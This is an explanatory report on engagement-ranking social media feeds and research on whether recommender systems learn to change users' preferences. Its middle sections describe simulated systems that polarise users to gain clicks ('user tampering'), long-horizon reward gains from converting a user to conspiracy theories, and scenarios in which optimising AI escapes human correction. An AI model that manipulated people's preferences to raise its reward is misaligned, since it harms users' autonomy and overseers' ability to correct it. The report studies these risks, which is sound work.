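# Engagement algorithms, human preferences and the case for protecting human agency

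## How engagement algorithms work and what it means to act against a preference

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a person sees, such as posts, videos or products. Recommender systems assemble the home feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter), which billions of people use. Most of these feeds rank items by predicted engagement, meaning how likely the person is to click, reply, share or keep watching. Companies tune their feeds for long sessions and frequent return visits because they can sell this attention to advertisers, as the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University explains. Critics argue that feeds built this way work against the people who use them, and legislators in many countries have begun to act on that argument.

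### The steps of a feed

The simplest kind of feed is chronological and shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Each time somebody opens the app, an engagement feed instead predicts which posts they are likely to engage with.

A large platform may hold billions of items, too many to examine closely, so an engagement algorithm first removes those that break the platform's rules and then picks a shortlist by a quick, rough method, according to *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by a working group of academics and industry veterans. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the code that X released in 2025 and found that its shortlist contains about 1,700 posts. Some come from accounts the user follows. The notes to X's May 2026 code (X, 2026) describe how the system finds the rest. One model turns the user's history into a string of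 numbers, another does the same for every post, and the system fetches the posts whose numbers best match the user's.

The platform then predicts how the user will react to each candidate post. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that most platforms base this prediction on how similar users engaged with similar posts. Two users count as similar mainly if they have reacted to the same things. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos. A model uses such records to estimate the probability of each possible reaction separately. X's notes list fifteen reactions, including likes, replies, reposts and pauses over the post, as well as negative reactions such as mutes, blocks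 and reports. X's prediction model is derived from the company's language model, Grok, and Mark Zuckerberg has told investors that Meta is merging language models with its own recommendation systems.

Fifteen probabilities do not yet make an order. The software multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + …

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts that can be accurate or inaccurate, from the weights, which are the platform's judgement of how much each reaction is worth. A platform can easily change the weights.

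An invented example shows how much that judgement matters. Suppose a like counts as 1 point and a reply as 10. Post A is a photograph of a friend's garden, and post B is a provocative remark about a local election.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with invented weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | (0.10 × 1) + (0.01 × 10) = 0.20 |
| Post B | 3% | 8% | (0.03 × 1) + (0.08 × 10) = 0.83 |

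Post B ranks higher, with about four times the score, although the user is more than three times as likely to like post A. Nobody at the company had to decide to promote argument. With equal weights, the two posts would tie at 0.11, and weighting replies more heavily than likes puts post B ahead. A penalty can reverse the order. If the user also had a 4% chance of hiding post B, and hiding a post had a weight of -20, post B's score would fall by 0.80 to 0.03.

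The ratio of 1 to 10 happens to match a real one. In the weights that X published in August 2026, a like counts 0.5 and a reply 5, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walk through the code. Li and Gao record a reply weight of 13.5 in 2023, which was 27 times the weight of a like. These weights multiply the predicted chance that a particular viewer will react, not the number of people who have already reacted. Some users misunderstood this and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, because the penalty for a report on X is 468 times the weight of a like. Reports are so rare that they would not affect the score without a large weight.

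The algorithm sorts posts by score to produce a draft feed, then adjusts it with further rules. On X, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third post keeps 43.75%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score. About 35 posts reach the feed.

When the user reacts to a post or scrolls past it, the software records what happened. Recent reactions become part of the user's history, which shapes the next shortlist and forecasts, and engineers also use the records of all users to retrain the models. People pay most attention to posts near the top, which biases the records, so engineers have to separate a user's interest in a post from the effect of its position. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes the process as a loop from behaviour to data, to the algorithm, to what people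 see, and back to behaviour.

Most of these particulars come from X because it was the first very large platform to publish its code in such detail. Even so, X has not published everything. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the running system depended on a model, service, list or setting missing from the 2025 release, and the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. X added the weights in its August 2026 release but held back the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, as Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Other companies describe their ranking only in general terms. Narayanan judges that the similarities between the major platforms far outweigh the differences, so X is a fair guide to how these algorithms work, though not to the specific numbers other platforms use.

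The forecasts are also less accurate than people tend to think. Narayanan reported in 2023 that users on most platforms engaged with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and that even on TikTok the figure was only a little over 5%. An algorithm that predicts one person's behavior poorly can still be very good at finding what will hold many people's attention, and Narayanan attributes its power, and sometimes its danger, to that aggregate effect.

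### From clicks to predicted engagement

Companies have changed what they choose to predict over time. In the late 1990s, Amazon based its recommendations on purchases, showing customers what other buyers of the same item had also bought. Social networks did not make much use of recommendation algorithms until the 2010s. Around 2010, Facebook sorted its feed with a hand-written formula called EdgeRank, which ranked a post higher if the user was close to the poster or if engineers thought that type of post was engaging, and lower as it aged.

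YouTube at first relied heavily on click-through rate, the share of people shown a video who click on it. Around 2011 to 2012 it moved to watch time and session length. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, give two explanations for the change, which they say may both be true. One is that relying on clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, whereas a viewer who keeps watching is more likely to have found something worth watching. The other is that longer sessions carry more advertisements. Researchers still disagree about whether watch time tracks satisfaction or favours videos that hold people's attention but that they do not value afterwards.

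Instagram dropped its chronological feed in 2016. TikTok, which launched the same year, built its whole product on viewing behaviour and made little use of whom a person follows. In 2018 Facebook introduced "meaningful social interactions", a weighted sum of predicted reactions like the one in the example, with an adjustment that favoured friends and family. Narayanan reads the adjustment as an attempt to give up some immediate engagement for later satisfaction, which the algorithm could not measure. The change misfired, with posts that provoked outrage gaining reach, and in 2019 Facebook realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material.

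In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its formula. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Narayanan welcomed the fact that the formula apparently gave no credit for merely pausing over a post, a measure that favours whatever people cannot help staring at. The August 2026 formula adds 0.004 for each predicted second of pausing.

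### Revealed, stated and reflective preferences

Clicks, watch time and weighted reactions are evidence of revealed preference, which is what a person's behaviour suggests they want. A stated preference is what the person says they want, in a survey or through a setting. A reflective preference is what the person would endorse wanting after thinking about it.

Suppose a woman watches videos of road accidents whenever they appear. Her behaviour suggests that she wants more of them, but in a survey she says she would like fewer. On reflection, she might conclude that she wants none, or she might decide that her interest is harmless and that she asked for fewer out of embarrassment. Stated and reflective preferences often agree, but people can answer a pop-up question as hastily as they click on a video.

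What people engage with and what they say they like can differ on a large scale. In 2018 Zuckerberg wrote that the closer a post comes to breaking Facebook's rules, the more people engage with it on average, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Moehring and colleagues don't question that difference, but they dispute the suggestion that the pattern is natural, since creators learn from the ranking what to make.

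Software can log behaviour and collect answers, but it cannot log a reflective preference, which depends on thinking that the person may never have done. Designers therefore look for indirect signs. Moehring and colleagues propose giving more weight to actions that take effort and intention, such as filling in a survey, saving a post or changing a setting, and less to a quick like or to sharing a link without opening it. They call the aim "long-term user value", meaning outcomes that fit a person's considered, forward-looking preferences.

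Replies show how uncertain such signs are. Li and Gao class a reply as a slow, thoughtful response because its author has to read the post and compose something. Their data from the 2024 US election lend this some support. Among posts with the same total engagement, those that linked to credible sites got 46% of their replies, reposts and quotes as replies, compared with 33% for those that linked to low-credibility sites. But Moehring and colleagues observe that people also write long comments during impulsive rants and comment on things they dislike. Post B would score 0.83 whether its 8% chance of a reply reflected a good discussion or a hostile argument.

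A claim that a feed acts against what people want is incomplete unless it specifies which kind of preference is meant: what people click on, what they say they want, or what they would endorse on reflection. A feed can follow a person's clicks faithfully and, by doing so, act against either of the others. Neither behaviour nor reflection automatically shows a person's truest preference, and theories of autonomy differ over which kind deserves protection.

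### Three complaints

Critics of engagement feeds often run together three complaints that call for different evidence and different remedies.

One complaint is that the feed serves impulse over reflection. According to Lerman, fast emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and more consistent from one person to the next. This makes them easier to predict, so a system trained to predict behaviour comes to favour the material that triggers them. This can happen without any change in the user, who already has both the impulse and the considered view. Researchers can look for the problem by comparing what a feed promotes with what its users say they value, as the study of 715 X users in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) did. If the complaint is right, better signals or different weights might fix the problem.

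Another complaint is that the feed changes what people want, which is called preference shift. Narayanan describes an ordinary way this could happen. To find out whether a user might like something new, a system has to show it, and showing it may create the interest. People have always picked up tastes from friends, teachers and newspapers, so a shift is not harmful in itself. But it is hard to detect, because a feed that had changed people's wants would suit them well afterwards, and they might sincerely report being satisfied, even after careful thought. Satisfaction surveys therefore cannot show whether preferences have shifted. Researchers need to know what the same people would have wanted without the feed, which usually means comparing them with a similar group who saw something else.

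The complaint about attention is that people spend more time on the feed than they mean to. Someone may enjoy every cookery video they watch in an evening, approve of their interest in cookery, and still have meant to stop two hours earlier. Moehring and colleagues list this kind of overuse, including lost sleep, as a separate harm that can arise "even if no particular item is objectionable". Ranking plays a part, since TikTok's two key metrics are how many users it retains and how long they stay. So does addictive design, meaning features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and repeated notifications that encourage compulsive use. Narayanan notes that platforms apply their behavioural expertise mostly to the interface, while the ranking algorithm largely looks for patterns in data. A company could therefore switch to a chronological feed and still keep autoplay.

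People take three positions on what to do about engagement algorithms. Some favour protective regulation, meaning laws that protect users from a service's influence by limiting who may use it, which features it may have or how it may rank content. Others argue that bans and design rules are too imprecise and do more harm than good. A third group wants to redesign the feed, either by changing what the algorithm optimises or by giving users control of it.

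## Why an algorithm may learn to change what people want

The formula that ranks posts on X adds up a user's likely reactions to each post and has no term for the user's future preferences. Even so, several AI researchers argue that a recommender system can come to change people's preferences without being designed to, because some changes increase engagement.

### Russell's argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, popularised the argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). An algorithm that maximises clicks can show people what they already like. It can also gain clicks by making people more predictable, since it is easier to choose items for somebody whose reactions vary little. Russell holds that feeds have pushed people towards political extremes because, as he said in the BBC's Reith Lectures (reviewed in the New Statesman, 2021),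 "users with more extreme preferences seemed to be more predictable".

The argument depends on some preferences being easier to satisfy than others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why this might be so. A platform may hold far more material for one taste than for another, and a strong taste may produce more engagement than a mild one. For example, someone who watches everything about one football club is easier to keep watching than someone who likes a bit of everything.

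Content must also be able to change preferences. In workshop slides, Franklin (2022) cites an experiment in which Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked people for their views and then secretly altered the recorded answers. Participants often changed their views to match the false record.

Finally, changing the user's tastes has to increase the system's reward. A system trained only to get the best immediate reaction is not rewarded for its effect on a user's future tastes. Long-horizon optimisation, which trains a system to maximise total reward over many interactions, does reward changes in taste that lead to higher rewards later. Engineers usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, records the rewards and gradually learns which sequences of actions earn the most in total. The user's tastes are then part of the environment that affects this total.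 Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, report that Facebook has begun to build reinforcement learning into its platform, and Carroll and colleagues mention work at YouTube.

An engagement algorithm can change what users want without anyone at the company intending it. Russell argues in *If We Succeed* (2022) that a machine needs no goals of its own to cause harm if people give it a fixed objective that leaves out something they care about. Here the objective is engagement, which leaves out whether users would agree to the change in their preferences.

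### Bob and the conspiracy theories

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the argument with one user, Bob. At each step, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories at first, so the system gets a reward of -100 the first time it shows him one. That showing also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one earns 100. Leaving Bob alone before he changes earns 10 a step, a value from the paper's mathematically identical example about a fitness assistant.

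| Steps counted | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | -100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over H steps, influencing Bob yields 100H - 200 and leaving him alone yields 10H. Influence yields more when H exceeds 200/90, or about 2.2, and so over any horizon of three steps or more. If leaving him alone yielded nothing, the two strategies would tie at two steps and influence would still yield more from three steps onward.

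The result depends more on how much the ordinary feed earns than on the size of the initial loss. If leaving Bob alone earned 90 points a step, influencing him would take more than 20 steps to earn more in total, and at 100 points a step it never would. If showing the first conspiracy theory lost 10,000 points instead of 100, influence would still come out ahead from step 113. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases where preferences can change once and cannot change back. If the best average reward is higher after the change than without it, causing the change always earns more over a long enough horizon.

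The example fits an engagement feed because people click based on what they want at the time. The original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later came to believe them, but his objection adds only one bad reaction to the total.

Bob ends up very pleased, but according to Carroll and colleagues, concluding that the system has done him a favour requires adding up a person's satisfaction over time and comparing the scores of two selves with different values. Philosophers dispute both steps. Either Bob could also change the total by changing his scores. The original Bob could block the change by giving the first step a much worse score, and the later Bob could respond by raising his own.

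### Training that finds the strategy

Bob's rewards are made up but plausible. The table makes the winning strategy easy to see, but real software would have to find such a strategy by trial and error.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a system that engineers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can rise because its predictions improve or because its users become easier to predict, and the accuracy score is not enough to tell which happened. Users may become easier to predict because individuals' interests change or because less predictable users leave.

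A short-sighted system should be unable to exploit either change, since the benefit comes later. Krueger and colleagues found that this safeguard can fail. They designed a game in which a program plays each round against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the program's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. Under ordinary training, a program set to count only the current round almost never cooperated. The researchers then trained populations of these programs, repeatedly replacing the worst performers with copies of the best. Many of these programs cooperated, partly because selection favoured those whose earlier moves had raised their later scores.

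Krueger and colleagues repeated the comparison in a simplified simulation of a news feed. Seeing an article at the top of the feed always raised a user's interest in its topic, and users returned more often when the top article interested them more. Systems trained with selection became accurate sooner, but they also changed users' interests faster and further. Among systems with less than 60% accuracy, however, selection was associated with smaller shifts than ordinary training. The researchers stress that they built the shifts into the simulation, so the experiment can show whether a training method enlarges them but not whether they occur in real life.

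Companies might create the same kind of selection by accident. If engineers run several versions of a feed for a few weeks and keep the one with the most engagement, they are selecting on delayed results, even if each version optimizes only for the next click. They could end up keeping the version that changes its users most.

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested software that plans ahead. Their simulated feed offers a user 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One of the five simulated users, the "strong left" user, starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Drawing on studies of polarisation, the researchers added a rule that seeing posts from the opposing side makes users more likely to click posts from their own, up to a 75% chance. The software had only a count of the posts it had offered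 from each source and the clicks they had received, with no access to the probabilities.

After training, the software showed posts to left-wing users in three stages. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it showed left-wing posts, which the users now clicked more often than they would have at the start. Each right-wing post shown to the strong left user lost 0.3 expected clicks at first, but once the user reached the 75% ceiling, each left-wing post gained 0.35. The software did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrist posts to the centrist, whom it could not polarise. It used the same stages on users who had not been part of its training.

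Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. They identify it by asking whether the same training would have led to different recommendations if recommendations had no effect on preferences. In this case it would have, because there would be no reason to keep offering right-wing posts to somebody who clicks on one in ten of them.

A much cruder method earned about as many clicks by offering posts at random for the first ten steps and then sticking to whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly produced the manipulative strategy even though a far less manipulative one did about as well. But the result also means that tampering gained little in this simulation, so a company could have given it up and lost almost no clicks.

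### Safe shifts and natural drift

People's preferences change even without a feed, and may change more than they would with one. In a 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to forecast, before a company launches a feed, how it would shift users' preferences, and to compare those shifts with the ones that would have happened anyway.

The model represents a user's preferences and each item as directions, like compass bearings. The closer an item's direction is to the user's, the more value the user gets from it. At each step, the system offers a mix of items, the user picks one, usually a fairly close match, and the user's preferences shift. The rule for this shift comes from an economic theory in which people adopt tastes they expect the available content to satisfy, while keeping some loyalty to their current tastes.

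A real company cannot observe preferences directly. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to infer them from what a system had offered and what users had picked, using 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each. The network predicted preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true rule. It could also simulate how the same users' preferences would change under a different feed.

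Deciding which changes are bad is harder. Carroll and colleagues avoid the question by naming a few "safe shifts", changes they trust not to be especially harmful, and treating any large departure from these as a warning. One safe shift is no change at all. Another is natural drift, which they approximate by letting users choose from random items. They then score a feed by how valuable the chosen items are to the user's current self, to the user's initial self, and to the self that natural drift would have produced.

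| Simulated system | Value to current self (engagement) | Value to initial self | Value to naturally drifting self | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | -0.08 | -1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-horizon with penalty for unsafe shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon system produced 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by moving users toward a narrow range of tastes, whereas natural drift left them more spread out. Its total score was 35% worse than the short-sighted system's, which was 40% worse than the penalised system's.

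Those percentages are easy to over-interpret, because the researchers gave the penalised system an advantage by training it to maximise the same three quantities that make up the total. The penalty's effect on engagement is more informative. Engagement was 30% lower than with the unpenalised long-horizon system, but only 8% lower than with the short-sighted one. The researchers also made simulated users more predictable when they had certain tastes, to give a long-horizon system a reason to push them towards those tastes. They acknowledge that some real settings will lack this feature.

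Natural drift is an imperfect standard because people without a recommender system do not choose from random items, and somebody who discovers a lasting love of astronomy through a feed has also departed from natural drift. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will sometimes penalise harmless feeds. The method can also understate harm. An unpenalised long-horizon system that they trained on simulated users scored 7.17 by the neural network's estimates, but its true score was 3.36. Its estimated score was still well below the penalised system's.

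### How short-sighted systems narrow tastes

In the 2022 simulation, the short-sighted recommender system drew users towards the same region of tastes as the long-horizon one, though more weakly. A feedback loop can shift tastes in this way without any planning, so keeping systems short-sighted would remove any incentive that comes from planning ahead but might not stop the shift.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user has an 11% chance of clicking on a cookery video and a 10% chance of clicking on a history video, and that each video shown raises the chance for its subject by one percentage point, up to 30%. A system that always shows the video most likely to get the next click will choose cookery. This raises the chance for cookery to 12%, so the system chooses it again, and after 19 videos the chance is 30% for cookery and still 10% for history. The user began with almost equal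 interests and is now three times as likely to click on cookery as on history. Researchers call this preference amplification. If history had started one point ahead, the system would have shown history videos instead.

The loop also narrows the platform's evidence about what the user likes. If the user comes back from a holiday in Rome curious about history, their clicks won't show it, because the feed has stopped offering history. The platform sees only clicks on cookery, so it cannot tell whether the user has lost interest in other subjects or is just no longer being shown them.

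Franklin describes a similar effect across many users. Systems tend to favour items that are already popular, and users can choose only from what they see, so their behaviour becomes more similar and easier to predict. This suits the platform's owners, though they often didn't intend it.

The cookery loop is not tampering under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, because the system would have shown cookery even if videos had no effect on taste. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition, which compares a person's preferences with those the person would have developed if the system had done nothing. By that standard, the loop counts as influence. A shorter horizon can remove the reward for deliberate-looking strategies, such as polarising a user first and satisfying them later, but it does not remove the loop.

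A shorter horizon can also make some kinds of influence more likely. Clickbait gets clicks now but reduces trust later, so a system that counts only the next click will show it to anyone who still trusts the feed. A system with a longer horizon takes the lost trust into account, and Carroll and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring long-horizon systems. Short horizons also rule out all slow influence, including the patient teaching of a difficult subject.

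### Which Bob should the system serve?

Another remedy is to record Bob's preferences at the start and judge everything by them, so that the system would gain nothing from his later enthusiasm for conspiracy theories. This protects his original preferences, whatever they are. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when he opens his account, the system will keep showing them, and if he later loses interest it will try to draw him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Kasirzadeh and Evans give an everyday example, in which a user who becomes interested in politics independently of the feed would keep getting recommendations suited to their earlier interests.

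Serving a person's initial preferences can even change them for the worse. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek dreams of being a poet, although being one would make him unhappy. An assistant that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry, and will keep encouraging him after he comes to hate it, because it still serves that initial ambition.

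Carroll and colleagues compared eight notions of alignment, each a different answer to the question of which preferences a system should serve. All eight either allow harmful influence or are so cautious that the system may do nothing.

| Notion of alignment | How it judges the system's actions | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each step | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
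| Final reward | By the person's preferences at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so influencing Bob pays even over a single step |
| Initial reward | By the person's preferences at the start | Locks preferences in, and pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences the person would have had without the system | Still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | By preferences at each step, provided they develop as they would have without the system | Often permits only inaction |
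| Myopic reward | By the current step alone | Still serves clickbait, and rules out useful long-term plans |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to decide what people should want |
| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences the person could come to have, none of which may rate the system worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction |

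Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to real-time reward, and the usual way of training chatbots on people's approval comes closest to final reward. ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. Among the strategies that pass its test of "unambiguous desirability" (the UD in the name), it selects one for which any change that would be better for one version of the person would be worse for another. It would allow a system to teach somebody a language if the person would approve both before and after. It doesn't help with Bob, because the original Bob and the conspiracy theorist disagree about everything the system could do except leave him alone.

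The fitness assistant example shows why a better formula may not solve the problem. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and does not want the assistant to nudge her to exercise. If it nudges her anyway, she becomes energetic and is glad it did, and from then on she wants to be nudged even when she is tired. The rewards are identical to Bob's, so a rule based only on rewards has to treat the two cases alike, even though many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories. To separate the cases, somebody has to judge which kinds of influence are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that designers can find acceptable compromises, since people manage to help friends whose wishes change even though they have no theory of how to do it.

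### How strong the incentive is in real feeds

In a statement published on a US Senate website, Russell lists manipulation by recommender systems as an existing risk and says these systems gradually modify people's preferences and personalities to make them more predictable. The models and simulations show only that a system can have an incentive to change its users and that ordinary training methods can lead it to act on that incentive. They do not show how large the incentive is on any deployed platform, because the researchers chose how easily their simulated users would change and how much engagement the change would bring. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence occurs in practice. Experiments on whether real feeds change opinions are covered later in this report.

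The effect could be small. Changing a person's tastes is hard, and a system may gain far more by finding better matches for the tastes people already have. Any benefit from changing tastes may also be hard to detect in training, because users engage with so few of the posts recommended to them that one post has a very faint effect on next month's clicks. That effect may still be clear in the records of billions of people.

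Some apparent shifts in what people want may also not be real. If a feed introduces someone to a gardening channel and they then watch every episode, their engagement rises and becomes more predictable, but they may have always liked gardening and only just found a good programme about it. The 2022 forecasting method is a first attempt to distinguish real shifts from apparent ones using records that platforms already collect, though it requires an assumption about how people choose between items.

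## The argument from a dystopian future

An incentive to change users' preferences may have little effect on today's feeds and much more on later ones. Several writers fear a future in which software predicts and influences people so well that they no longer steer their own lives or their society, and in which few of them mind. Their claims fit together into one argument, although none of them states it in quite this form:

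1. Systems that predict and influence people will grow much stronger.
2. The targets these systems pursue will differ from what people want on reflection.
3. People whose wants the systems have changed will not object, so the usual warning signs will fail.
4. Competition will stop any one company or user from leaving.
5. Society should therefore protect human agency, the capacity to form one's own aims and act on them, before anyone has fully proved the harm.

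The claims about power, targets, silence and competition are predictions, so evidence can support or undermine them, though any claim about what people want on reflection also involves a judgement about which wants count. The call to act early is a recommendation, and it depends on further assumptions about what would be lost by waiting.

### More power over measurable targets

The historian Yuval Noah Harari expresses the prediction about power as a formula in Luckbox's *A Future Without Free Will*: biological knowledge × computing power × data = the ability to hack humans. In his example, an algorithm tracks somebody's browsing, and Coca-Cola uses the results to show them the advertisement with the shirtless man instead of the one with the shirtless woman, without the viewer ever finding out. Taken literally, the formula implies that doubling all three ingredients would give eight times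 the ability, but nobody has measured such a relationship. Influence could instead level off if there is a limit to how much any sequence of posts can sway a person. Experiments on AI persuasion can help settle whether it does.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explains why more power might serve the wrong ends. A campaign that wants a man's vote can test messages on him and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping him decide whether the candidate would bring about the kind of society he wants, because nobody can quickly check whether the help succeeded. It is also easier to raise people's reported satisfaction with their lives than to help them live well. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, since it lets companies and governments search through huge numbers of strategies for whatever raises a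 measured score.

For a while, people notice when the score stops tracking what they care about, and they correct it. YouTube did so when it replaced clicks with watch time. Christiano fears that the systems will eventually become too complicated for people to correct. People would then leave the corrections to other systems, which would also optimize for something easy to measure.

Matt Yglesias describes the gap from the user's side in a 2022 column in his newsletter, Slow Boring. A teacher once recommended a three-volume history of government to him, and decades later he still remembers what it said. The teacher was judging what would help him become a better version of himself, whereas a company trains its feed to keep him watching. Yglesias compares the result with overeating. Food was scarce for most of human history, so it made sense to eat more than necessary whenever possible. The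 same appetite makes people overweight when food is always available, and a manufacturer can exploit it by making Doritos slightly more compulsive. Yglesias regards his wish to stop snacking as his authentic preference and "just one won't hurt" as self-deception, and he denies that people who finish the bag have shown what they really want.

James Williams makes a stronger claim in *Extracts from Stand Out of Our Light*, the prize essay behind a 2018 book. Williams argues that digital technologies favour impulses over intentions, which distracts people first from what they mean to do and later from the lives they mean to live. Worse, the technologies may weaken people's capacity for reflection and self-control, and with it their ability to "want what we want to want", a phrase taken from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. On this view, an engagement feed ignores people's reflective preferences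 and also weakens their ability to form them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry to whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they could not run without people. A destructive ideology, for example, needed people to spread it, so it tended to die out if it ruined the communities that held it. That limit weakens once AI systems can create, select and pass on ideas. Companies already test how well content holds attention, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to search for gripping content far more systematically. It might find superstimuli, material much more gripping than anything on social media now. People and institutions following their own short-term incentives could produce this outcome without anyone planning it. Feeds are only one part of the case in *Gradual Disempowerment*,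 which is mostly about AI replacing human labour and judgement. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence.

Some critics doubt that people's real wants can be separated so neatly from what machines give them. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire. A writer in The New Atlantis objected in 2021 that this flatters us, because when a machine built to satisfy our desires produces something ugly, we may be learning what those desires were. In a later column, *More streaming video is bad*, Yglesias rejects the commentator Dan Williams's view that the audience is to blame, but he also thinks that media professionals and academics sometimes talk about algorithms as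 if an alien presence were brainwashing people.

Even if the separation holds, stronger systems won't necessarily pursue worse targets. A model that can predict what will keep somebody watching might also predict what they will be glad to have watched, and a company could train it towards that target instead. Christiano's scenario assumes that people fail at "intent alignment", which roughly means getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. In the comments below the post, Christiano said the median expectation was that people would succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman argued in the same discussion that people with fairly well aligned AI would use it to undo things like click-maximising manipulation on Facebook.

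Both replies help less with feeds than with other AI systems, because the company that owns a feed also operates it. A feed that did exactly what that company wanted could still maximise advertising revenue. Whether a feed's targets drift further from users' considered wishes depends at least as much on business models and law as on technical progress.

### Why people might not object

Customers normally correct a bad product by complaining or going elsewhere. Bob, the imaginary user whom a system turned into a conspiracy theorist, would do neither, because he ends up delighted with the system that changed him. Williams's argument suggests a subtler failure, in which people keep their old values but seldom check their habits against those values.

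Christiano's version does not require anyone's wants to change. Many people sense that something has gone wrong, but at no point does everyone agree that it has. Incomes are rising, and companies and officials have become very good at making things look fine. Well-informed people disagree in good faith about whether the new arrangements are worse than the old ones. Kulveit and colleagues add that societies need time to develop "antibodies", a shared awareness of a new danger and how to handle it. People took decades to become wary of spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction, and subtler forms of each may now arrive faster than people can learn.

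In *You Must Become an Algorithmic Problem*, Jose Marichal (2025) describes users' acceptance of algorithms as an unspoken contract. People give up choosing what to read and watch, and in return they escape the "anxiety of choice". Marichal suspects that they also become more predictable, because models cannot predict changeable people and so work better when people change less. He concedes that if algorithms rule over us, "we are not acting like it".

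That concession exposes the weakest point in the argument. As before, users may be content because the feed suits them or because it has changed them. If complaints count as evidence of harm and a lack of complaints as evidence of deeper harm, then nothing users say could count against the argument.

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose 90% of users would say they were content whether or not the feed had changed them. Finding them content should then not change anyone's estimate of the danger. Defenders of the argument may fairly say that satisfied users do not prove a feed safe, but they may not treat that satisfaction as a sign that it is dangerous.

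Other evidence can still test the prediction. If feeds stop people from objecting, long-term heavy users should object less than similar people who have just joined or who use a different feed. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that do not rely on satisfaction, such as the share of widely consumed content that people rather than AI systems create, and tests of how strongly AI models can move people emotionally. In a talk reported in Nick Jarvis's *Age of the machines* (2022), the technology writer Kevin Roose recommends that people check themselves by listing a day's choices, from music to the route to work, and asking which ones an app helped make. Roose calls handing over such decisions without noticing "machine drift".

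The prediction already looks wrong in its most sweeping form, because heavy users do object. Yglesias quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who found that the more he watched Instagram's Reels, the more boring his friends' posts seemed, and who felt guilty about it. Thompson's tastes had apparently shifted, but not his opinion of how he ought to spend his time. The comparison with food supports this, since many people who overeat know they do, wish they didn't, and still find it hard to stop. If feeds work like snacks, the problem is mainly self-control, and researchers can learn a good deal about it by asking people.

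### Why nobody leaves alone

Suppose two platforms each earn 10 with calmer feeds. If only one switches to an engagement feed, it earns 13 and its rival falls to 5. If both switch, each earns 8. A platform earns more by switching whatever its rival does, so both switch and end up worse off than before. These numbers are invented, but *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) describes the same collective action problem. One of its real examples is predictive policing. A police chief who realises that the software is biased may keep using it because dropping it could raise the department's reported crime rate and damage the chief's career.

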